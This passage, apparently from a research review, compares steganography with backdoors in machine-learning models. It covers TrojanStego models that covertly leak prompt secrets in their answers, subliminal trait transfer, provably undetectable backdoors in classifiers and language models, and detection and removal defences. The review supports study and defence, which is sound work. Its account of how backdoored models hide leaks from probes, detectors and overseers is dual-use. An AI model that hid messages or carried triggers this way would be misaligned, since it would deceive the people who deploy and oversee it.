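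Leading image detectors fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the training and test images came from different datasets, in tests reported in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026). The paper's own detector stayed at 76.6% or above when the hiding networks differed from those used in training. Image researchers have also begun to include such changes in benchmarks. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tests detectors on known methods in new kinds of image, and separately on methods absent from training.

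Text has no shared benchmark of this kind. Papers differ in their prompts, language models and detectors, which makes their scores hard to compare. Many do use the same old datasets. Of the 60 detectors in Yan and colleagues' survey, 46 used a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 used film reviews from 2011.

### When hidden messages are rare

Almost all these tests also use equal numbers of cover texts and stegotexts. Yan and colleagues note that accuracy and F1 suit roughly balanced samples, and a real warden's mail is nothing like balanced. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a message, and her detector catches 99% of stegotexts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary letters. That is better than nearly every result above. Out of a million letters:

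| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stegotexts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary letters | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. If the detector caught 85% of hidden messages and wrongly flagged 15% of ordinary texts, which is closer to the best results on human news, about one alarm in 1,800 would be correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the warden would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. A test on a few hundred texts is too small to measure a rate that low.

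She can reduce this problem by pooling the results from each sender's letters and judging the sender instead of each letter. Suppose one sender in 10,000 hides a message in every letter and the rest never do. The odds that a given sender is guilty start at 1 to 9,999. With the 99% detector, each flagged letter multiplies those odds by $0.99/0.01 = 99$. The probability of guilt is about 1% after one flagged letter, about 50% after two in a row, and 99% after three.

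This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but Pang's results suggest that they often do not. An innocent prisoner who drafts every letter with a chatbot may set off the detector every time, and each further letter would make the warden more certain of a hidden message that isn't there. She could guard against this by comparing the letters with ordinary output from the same chatbot, but that comparison will not expose Alice either if she uses a scheme with zero divergence.

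## What do backdoors and steganography have in common?

An attacker who knows the trigger can get unusual behaviour from a model that looks ordinary to everyone else, much as Bob can use his key to read a message in a letter that looks ordinary to the warden. The table compares backdoors and steganography in their simplest forms.

| | Steganography | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | Alice and Bob share a key | The attacker knows the trigger |
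| What they alter | A text, or the choice of words in a new one | A model, and later the inputs that carry the trigger |
| Who decodes | Bob | The model |
| Information carried | Up to several bits a token | One bit is enough: trigger present or absent |
| What the observer sees | Every letter, but not the key | Training data, weights, inputs or only outputs, depending on access |
| What counts as failure | The warden suspects a message, or Bob can't read it | A defender finds or removes the backdoor, or the trigger doesn't work |

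### Where the likeness holds

Backdoors and steganography both use a secret to separate special inputs from ordinary ones, and both succeed if nobody without the secret can tell them apart. For a backdoor, this means that the altered model must look like a clean model and a triggered input must look like any other input. A model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" can pass every routine test, but someone reading the prompt may still notice the phrase.

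The second test is awkward for the attacker because the model itself must recognise triggered inputs. If it relies on a visible feature, such as biblical style, a defender can in principle learn to recognise that feature too. The attacker can instead give the model a key, like Bob's. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does this, with a message hidden in an altered prompt as the trigger. The key must then be somewhere in the model, where a defender with the weights can at least look for it.

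### Where it breaks down

Alice needs many bits to send an escape plan. A trigger only has to make the model switch policies, so the attacker can spread a single bit over a whole prompt. But a signal that ordinary text produces half the time would be useless as a trigger, so a trigger has to be hard to match by chance, like a password or the prisoners' check bits. If the trigger is a hidden code of $k$ bits, and ordinary prompts decode to random bits, a prompt sets off the backdoor by accident with probability $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for 20 bits.

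The other big difference is that the defender may have the receiver, which in a backdoor attack is the model itself. The warden can read Bob's mail but can't see what he is thinking, whereas someone who has downloaded a suspect model can run it on millions of inputs, read its weights and internal activity, and retrain it. But an attacker may need to use a trigger only once, while Alice gives the warden more evidence with every letter she sends.

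### Four places for a hidden signal

A signal can be hidden in a language model's training data, weights, prompts or outputs, and each location requires a different test.

| Place | Example | Detection question |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Number sequences that pass on a liking for cats | Will these examples teach a model something that a reader can't see in them? |
| Weights | A file stored in the last digits of the weights | Do these numbers hold anything besides what the model needs for its task? |
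| Prompts | A request with an encoded trigger | Does this input contain a signal that the model will act on? |
| Outputs | A summary that spells out a password | Does this answer carry information to somebody other than its reader? |

Attackers took ideas for triggers from steganography early on. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) used it to make triggers for image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues used invisible characters in much the same way for text.

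Weights have room for hidden data because small changes to them barely affect the model's output. Software often stores each weight as a 32-bit number, and flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of malicious software hidden in other files, describes how researchers hid a 36.9 MB malicious file in a 178 MB image classifier, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1%. Unlike a backdoor, such a file does nothing until a separate program extracts it.

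An active warden can destroy data hidden this way without detecting it first. *GrayShield* (2026) notes that existing detection methods flag a suspicious checkpoint but leave the hidden data in place, and proposes overwriting the bits that could hold it. This would probably not remove a learned backdoor, because the method is useful only if it preserves the model's behaviour, and the backdoor is part of that behaviour.

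*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) comes closer to a backdoor. The carrier is an image classifier, and a secret key rearranges its weights into a second network that identifies people. An inspector has to decide whether the carrier contains a secret model. As in a backdoored model, one set of weights supports two behaviours and a secret selects between them, but the user applies the secret to the weights instead of putting it in the input.

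### TrojanStego: secrets in a model's answers

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle et al., 2025) combines the two techniques. An attacker fine-tunes a model to hide parts of its prompt in its answers, then publishes it as a tool for a task such as summarising documents. A company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, believing that nothing confidential can leave. The attacker only has to read what the company publishes, or email the company and wait for a reply written with the model. Here the model has the role of Alice, and the company unknowingly passes on the hidden message.

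Meier and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor because the model hides information during regular use, without needing a rare input. In their experiments, though, a label such as "Key:" marked the secret in the prompt, and that label works much like a trigger. Changing the label to "Password" or "Secret" made little difference.

The secrets were strings of four lower-case letters, each sent as 32 bits at one bit per token. Only 456,976 such strings exist, so each message contains about 19 bits of information. Range coding hid 3.57 bits per token in Llama 2's text, but there the sender controlled the choice of every word, whereas TrojanStego has to work in a model that somebody else is running. The results below are for secrets that were not in the models' training data.

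| Model | Prompts | Bits correct | Whole secret correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Seen in training | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 8B | New | 97.1% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Seen in training | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| Ministral 8B | New | 92.1% | 59.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 87% as the accuracy on held-out prompts, but in the detailed results that figure is for prompts the model was trained on. The 56–60% on new prompts is more relevant to an attacker who can't predict what a victim will ask. The errors cluster in certain answers. If they fell at random, getting 92.1% of the bits right would recover the whole secret only about 7% of the time. An attacker who can collect three answers containing the same secret does much better by taking a majority vote on each bit, which recovered the whole secret 97% of the time with Ministral and 100% with Llama.

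Long surrounding text was a bigger obstacle. When the researchers put the secret in the middle of an encyclopedia article, the share of bits recovered correctly fell from 96% to 71%. Guessing would give 50%.

Paraphrasing the whole answer should destroy the message, because a replaced token gives the wrong bit half the time and an inserted or deleted one shifts all the bits after it. Meier and colleagues infer this from the design and did not test it. They did check whether the models repeat the secret later in an answer, which would leave a usable copy if only the opening were edited. From the second block of 32 tokens, they recovered about 98% of the bits with Llama and 87–89% with Ministral. A light edit may therefore leave the secret readable.

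The attack has other weaknesses. Three people who knew that some answers came from a compromised model identified them with 79–80% accuracy when judging answers one at a time, and 86–91% when comparing pairs. They recognised the answers by their odd spellings and capital letters. Further fine-tuning on about 1,500 clean examples reduced the share of bits recovered correctly from 96% to 65%, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, recovery was no better than guessing.

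### Leaking or merely fine-tuned?

Any fine-tuning changes a model's word choices, so a defender who studies only the answers cannot treat a difference from the original model as proof that the new one is leaking. A similar problem misled detectors of machine-written text. The annotators in the TrojanStego study were not asked to tell leaking models from innocently fine-tuned ones.

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, argue that traditional steganalysis is ill suited to this task. They show that TrojanStego has no effective key, since a simple classifier learned to decode its answers perfectly. They also build a keyed version that is harder to decode without the key. Most of their leaking models stayed within the range of perplexity and KL divergence that heavy fine-tuning can produce.

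Their theoretical argument is weaker. They calculate that a model could hide ten bits per token at a divergence of only 0.038 bits from the original. They assume that the token needed to carry the message is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3. But ten bits allow 1,024 messages, so the token needed will usually be much less likely than that. If its probability were one in 10,000, the same formula would give a divergence of about 1.9 bits, which should be far easier to notice. Measurements of perplexity and divergence also don't rule out that a trained detector could pick up other patterns.

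Westphal and colleagues propose putting known test secrets into prompts and training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict them from the model's internal activity. In most of their leaking models, a probe on the last layer predicted the hidden bits with 95–100% accuracy, against about 60% in the original models. That probe requires knowledge of the code, but another that tried to recover the secret directly also did better on most leaking models than on the originals. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models that evaded such probes while still leaking 58–79% of secrets in full. A specially designed set of test prompts nevertheless exposed all five.

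### Subliminal learning: traits in unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction. When asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", students trained this way sometimes name cats much more often than before fine-tuning.

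In the original experiments the effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\Delta$ gives the teacher its trait. On a given prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each weight affects the output. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the two outputs moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

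$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also doesn't show that a particular trait will transfer. It applies only loosely to a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because the instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights.

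Later experiments support the claim that a shared base helps, but they conflict on whether it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families, and found no transfer in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some, mostly in much smaller models. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the chosen animal more than any of the control students did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

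| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All four results are statistically clear, but transfer between different models was usually slight. In Pythia, the largest effects often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined. But when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its finished text, unrelated models did about as well as matched ones in several comparisons. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those of animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Removing these names from the training signal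 sharply reduced the transfer.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. It was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always require an adapter.

Nief's team also found something very like an accidental backdoor. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. When the instruction called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%. The student had learned to express the trait mainly in the setting where it had seen the numbers, although nobody had chosen a trigger.

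In subliminal learning, unlike steganography, no sender encodes a message and no key exists to read one. Bob can decode a stegotext by following a procedure, but the only known way to receive a subliminal trait is to train a suitable model on the data. That student model acquires a tendency instead of a string of bits. This can happen by accident when a developer trains one model on another's output.

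The data may still contain statistical traces. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. A warden with a clean set of numbers for comparison might notice the odd frequencies, but she could not infer from them that the subject was cats. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models, so more of the signal in those models must lie in the order of the numbers.

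An attacker could exploit subliminal learning by choosing the teacher model's preferences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack that works across model families and survives both filtering and paraphrasing of the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds subliminal learning in eight new kinds of task and presents a method that identified and prevented it without harming performance on those tasks.

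### Backdoors as ownership marks

A model's owner can also plant a backdoor in it to prove later where it came from. The owner trains the model to give specific, unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If a suspiciously similar model turns up elsewhere, the owner sends it those inputs and counts how many answers match. This works with black-box access, which is usually all the owner has to a stolen model.

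If the set contains 20 inputs, each with one of ten labels chosen at random, an unrelated model should match about two. The probability that it matches ten or more is about seven in a million, so even a copy that has lost half the mark would be strong evidence. The owner also has to show that the inputs and labels were chosen before the dispute, for instance by depositing a sealed record of them. Otherwise anyone could search a model for inputs that produce strange answers and claim to have planted them.

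The mark must be as hard to notice as a hidden message and as durable as a watermark, because a thief may fine-tune the model before using it. TrojanStego's behaviour would make a poor mark because it faded after a few thousand clean examples. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining would suit an owner better, since it survived three later stages of training. This durability is a problem for defenders, who want to remove backdoors. A method that removes unknown backdoors will tend to remove ownership marks too, and detecting a backdoor doesn't by itself show whether it is there to harm anyone.

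### Has anyone used steganalysis against backdoors?

Attackers have borrowed more from steganography than defenders have from steganalysis, and there are very few direct tests of steganalysis against backdoors. *DeepDefense* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol based on steganalysis for detecting and mitigating backdoors, but it deals with images. For text, no published test appears to have run an established steganalysis detector on poisoned examples or triggered prompts. The closest work, on leaking models, examines the models' answers and internal activity, not the data that planted the behaviour.

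The two fields use some of the same tools under different names. A filter that flags "cf" because the word is improbable applies the same principle as a warden who looks for improbable synonyms. A detector trained on stegotexts might do better against triggers spread through a whole text, such as the output of a particular paraphrasing program. But it would have to work with unfamiliar triggers, unfamiliar writing and very few positive cases, conditions that researchers in text steganalysis have mostly avoided testing. It would not detect a trigger that is simply a topic, because nobody has altered the text.

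False alarms would matter less to a developer filtering training data than they do to the warden. Because so few documents in a corpus are poisoned, nearly every alarm would be false, but the developer can delete a flagged document without accusing anyone. If a detector caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, deleting everything flagged would remove only about 1% of the data.

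## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better detector might still find it. Cryptographers therefore ask for a proof that no test can find the backdoor in a practical amount of computing time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined this kind of undetectability precisely and gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

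In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to people the model would otherwise turn down.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. This is the computational definition of security from steganography, applied to models instead of texts. The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, and the white-box test gets both the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls the white-box guarantee strictly stronger, because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box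 test.

### Signatures, generators and obfuscation

The proofs rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build digital signatures and pseudorandom generators, two of the tools used below, from any one-way function.

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

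A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The generator used here doubles the seed's length. With four-bit seeds, it could produce at most 16 of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, so at least 93.75% of those strings would have no seed. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that a truly random 256-bit string has a seed is at most $2^{-128}$.

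Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation has a narrower guarantee: if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, one program might compute $(a+b)^2$ and the other $a^2+2ab+b^2$. The guarantee does not cover programs that differ on even one input. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied hardness assumptions.

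### A signature check inside a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to put a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before. In the loan example, the company signs the main contents of an application and writes the signature into the application's unimportant digits.

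Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even if they can read the weights. But someone who reads the weights may see that the model contains a signature check, which a classifier without a backdoor doesn't need, and infer that the model has a backdoor.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees altered applications can't learn to alter new ones, because each needs its own signature. It can also resist fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a similar-sized one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The new network has enough error correction that changing any single weight has no effect, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting the weights. However, a customer who fine-tuned the model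 and saw no change would have good reason to be suspicious.

### When the defender can read the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues had to restrict themselves to two simple kinds of network. One of them, the random Fourier feature model, has a single hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker uses the same data and training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. For example, an angle of 0.1 turns, whose cosine is 0.81, becomes 0.6 turns, whose cosine is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the classification.

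Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If the customer demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data, the company could supply one even when using these numbers, so the customer would also have to control or verify the source of random numbers.

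This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the secret vector by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the model, which would leave an attacker who has the key with little advantage.

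Their own construction avoids that problem in deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The attacker chooses the matrix so that adding a secret vector to any input changes the input greatly but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. When the compression is strong, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. This guarantee is closer to Cachin's definition of security for hidden messages than to the computational one.

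Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a faint pattern to a small part of the weights of ordinary pre-trained image classifiers and cover it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

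Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy that has only the noise added. They argue that a detector must accept the noisy copy because it contains no backdoor. But a cautious buyer could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights. Comparing the model with the published original would show that somebody had changed it, but not whether the change included a backdoor.

### Hiding a second language model

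Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that an honest company obfuscates its models before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. The company trains a model, converts it into a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates), obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network. The attacker does the same but inserts a backdoor before obfuscating.

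The trigger is a secret code hidden in the prompt. A steganographic function $\sigma$ takes a prompt $x$ and a code $m$ and returns an altered prompt, from which $\sigma^{-1}$ recovers the code:

$$\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(x,m)) = m$$

Let $f$ be the honest language model and $\hat f$ a malicious one. A model $\tilde f$ is backdoored if there is a condition $E$ on the decoded message such that, for every prompt $t$,

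$$\tilde f(t) \approx \begin{cases} \hat f(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t)) = 1 \\ f(t) & \text{if } E(\sigma^{-1}(t)) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The model again has two policies, but the trigger is now a property of the decoded message instead of the visible text. The attacker picks a random code $s^*$, runs it through a pseudorandom generator $G$ and stores only the result, $r = G(s^*)$, in the model. For each prompt, the model decodes a candidate code $s$ and switches to $\hat f$ if $G(s) = r$. Someone who found $r$ still couldn't work back to $s^*$.

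The obfuscation has to hide that the check exists at all. The proof compares three circuits:

- The clean circuit contains only the honest model.
- The dud circuit also contains the malicious model and the check, but $r$ is a truly random string, so almost certainly no code will ever pass.
- The live circuit is the same as the dud, except that $r = G(s^*)$, so the attacker's code passes.

The clean and dud circuits give the same output on every prompt, so no efficient test can tell them apart after obfuscation. The dud and live circuits differ only in whether $r$ is random or pseudorandom, and the generator makes those indistinguishable. A test that could tell the clean circuit from the live one would therefore have to break either the obfuscator or the generator.

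The obfuscator's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, and the live circuit contains two language models. The argument therefore works only if an honest company pads its circuit with idle gates to match.

Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that indistinguishability obfuscation alone is too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this by assuming that honest models are obfuscated too, since a tester could easily tell an obfuscated network from an ordinary one. If honest developers don't release obfuscated models, a tester could detect the attack from the obfuscation alone.

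### The prompt is still exposed

The theorem for language models covers only the model. The attacker still has to send a prompt containing the code, and whether that prompt looks ordinary depends entirely on $\sigma$. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable $\sigma$ exists and treat building one as outside the scope of their paper.

The equation in their definition also requires only correct decoding, not that the altered prompt look natural or keep its meaning. A function that discarded the prompt and wrote out the code as a list of "yes" and "no" would satisfy the equation.

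Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a dictionary of common typing errors as an example of a more discreet method. The correct spelling of a listed word stands for 0 and the misspelling for 1. They say a casual observer would not detect the message. But a code of 128 random bits would require a prompt with 128 listed words, about 64 of them misspelled. If ordinary users misspell 2% of such words, a prompt with that many would normally contain two or three errors, so a spell checker would be enough to find the triggered one. A short prompt could not carry the code, although the definition requires $\sigma$ to work on every prompt.

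An attacker could do better with a scheme that hides bits in a language model's word choices. At the rate that range coding achieved with GPT-2, a passage of about 22 tokens could carry the whole code and follow the same distribution as the model's ordinary output. The passage might still look odd at the end of an unrelated request. Nobody has shown that a single function can hide a long code in any user's request while preserving the request and producing text that passes as that user's own writing.

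The construction for language models also leaves out the signatures that make the classifier version non-replicable. Every triggered prompt contains the same code. A defender who knows the decoding method and captures one such prompt can read the code and block any other prompt that contains it.

She can also be an active warden and change prompts before they reach the model. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that another language model could correct the typos, and that adding noise to the input would disrupt the version for classifiers. They say an attacker could modify the method to survive such defences, but they do not construct an example.

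### What the proofs assume

The table lists the main constructions and their assumptions. One assumption concerns sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that appears in only a few coordinates of noisy data.

| Construction | Models it covers | Defender's access | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
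| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random features | White-box | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | One hidden layer with random weights | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
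| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with noise in the weights | White-box | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | White-box | None for undetectability; lattice problems for keeping others from doing the same |

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. Even proving that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for lattice problems would remove the guarantee of undetectability for random Fourier features, but would not automatically provide a detector. The signature backdoor is less vulnerable to a single breakthrough because it works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could switch to one that was still secure.

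The white-box constructions are also far from usable on the language models people download. Indistinguishability obfuscation is too inefficient to use on a real network, as Bogdanov and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues point out. The other constructions in the table cover image classifiers or networks with restricted designs. In 2024, Draguns and others built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, so that even someone with the weights could not feasibly find the trigger. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this does not achieve full white-box undetectability. As with the signature check, someone may be able to see that a backdoor is there without being able to set it off.

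### Can poisoned data install a secret key?

An attacker who supplies only training data cannot insert circuits or choose the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this attacker cannot protect the trigger rule cryptographically either. The proof covers poisoning in which the secret affects training only through the examples' labels or responses.

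A backdoor works on new inputs only if the model learned the trigger rule from the poisoned examples during training. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. Poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

Kaneko illustrates this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. For a list $x$ and secret weights $w$, the input is a trigger if

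$$\langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

In the easy version, $w$ picks out one position, so the rule depends only on whether the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, all the weights are random. The attacker and the defender trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Secret rule | Backdoored model's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
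|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the models memorised many of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to be cryptographically secure, so this failure shows the limits of ordinary fine-tuning more than the strength of the cryptography. The defender also nearly matched the backdoored models on established attacks. For example, on triggers based on HiddenKiller's sentence structure, the defender averaged 84% and the backdoored models 86%.

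Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a real defender usually lacks. In one experiment, the defender instead got examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger required three to eight strings to appear together, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, so a poisoned backdoor could still be hard to notice. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights, as in Lazarus, or who designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

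### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to judge individual inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has received.

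The defender can use the suspect function to train its own replacement. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs, labelled by the suspect function, has only about an 18% chance of including an affected one. The defender learns a new function from the sample, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input being checked. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

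This works if samples of that size are enough to learn the function. The relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of functions can assign every possible combination of labels. For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

So the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in $d$. Large networks have enormous VC dimensions, which makes the guarantee very weak for them. The general method also takes exponential time, though it becomes efficient for any efficiently learnable class.

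Some defences are much faster than learning. For example, a decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of a long series of tests, so the defender can flag inputs that take an unusually long path. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, based on how those models compute an answer.

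For Boolean circuits in general, they prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Their attacker starts with a function whose labels look random, flips the label of one random input and obfuscates the result. Even when given the whole circuit and the triggering input, the defender can do no better than guess whether the circuit has a backdoor. Steganalysis would not help, because the trigger is a random input like any other, unlike a prompt full of typos. The theorem rules out a defence that works for every circuit, but it does not show that useful models are impossible to defend, since nobody would deploy a classifier whose labels look random.

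The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that allowing this would make undetectable backdoors too easy to insert. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a malicious publisher could use other methods. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense.

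### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

They start with a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$ reliably, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, then add the results. With $n = 100$, $x = 20$, $y = 30$ and $u = 57$, the results are 77 and 73, which add up to 150, or 50 modulo 100. All three calculations are correct more than half the time, so repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer removes nearly all the errors.

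An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every calculation that involves 20, since these make up only a small share of all inputs. A secure method must query the model only at points that each look like a random input, so that an attacker can't target them without making the model inaccurate overall. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this when the true answers follow a nearly linear rule. For a suspicious input, they pick two random points that lie on a straight line with it, query the model at both and extrapolate to estimate the answer. They repeat this several times and take the median estimate.

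The number of queries does not depend on the input dimension, and the method needs no new training data. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so for inputs with $n$ dimensions, guaranteeing an error of at most $\delta$ requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. A refined version relaxes this requirement if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. Other versions handle polynomial rules and some functions that depend on only a few features of the input.

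The defender doesn't need access to the weights for any of this, or any assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample. The only security assumption is that the task's correct answers roughly follow one of these mathematical rules.

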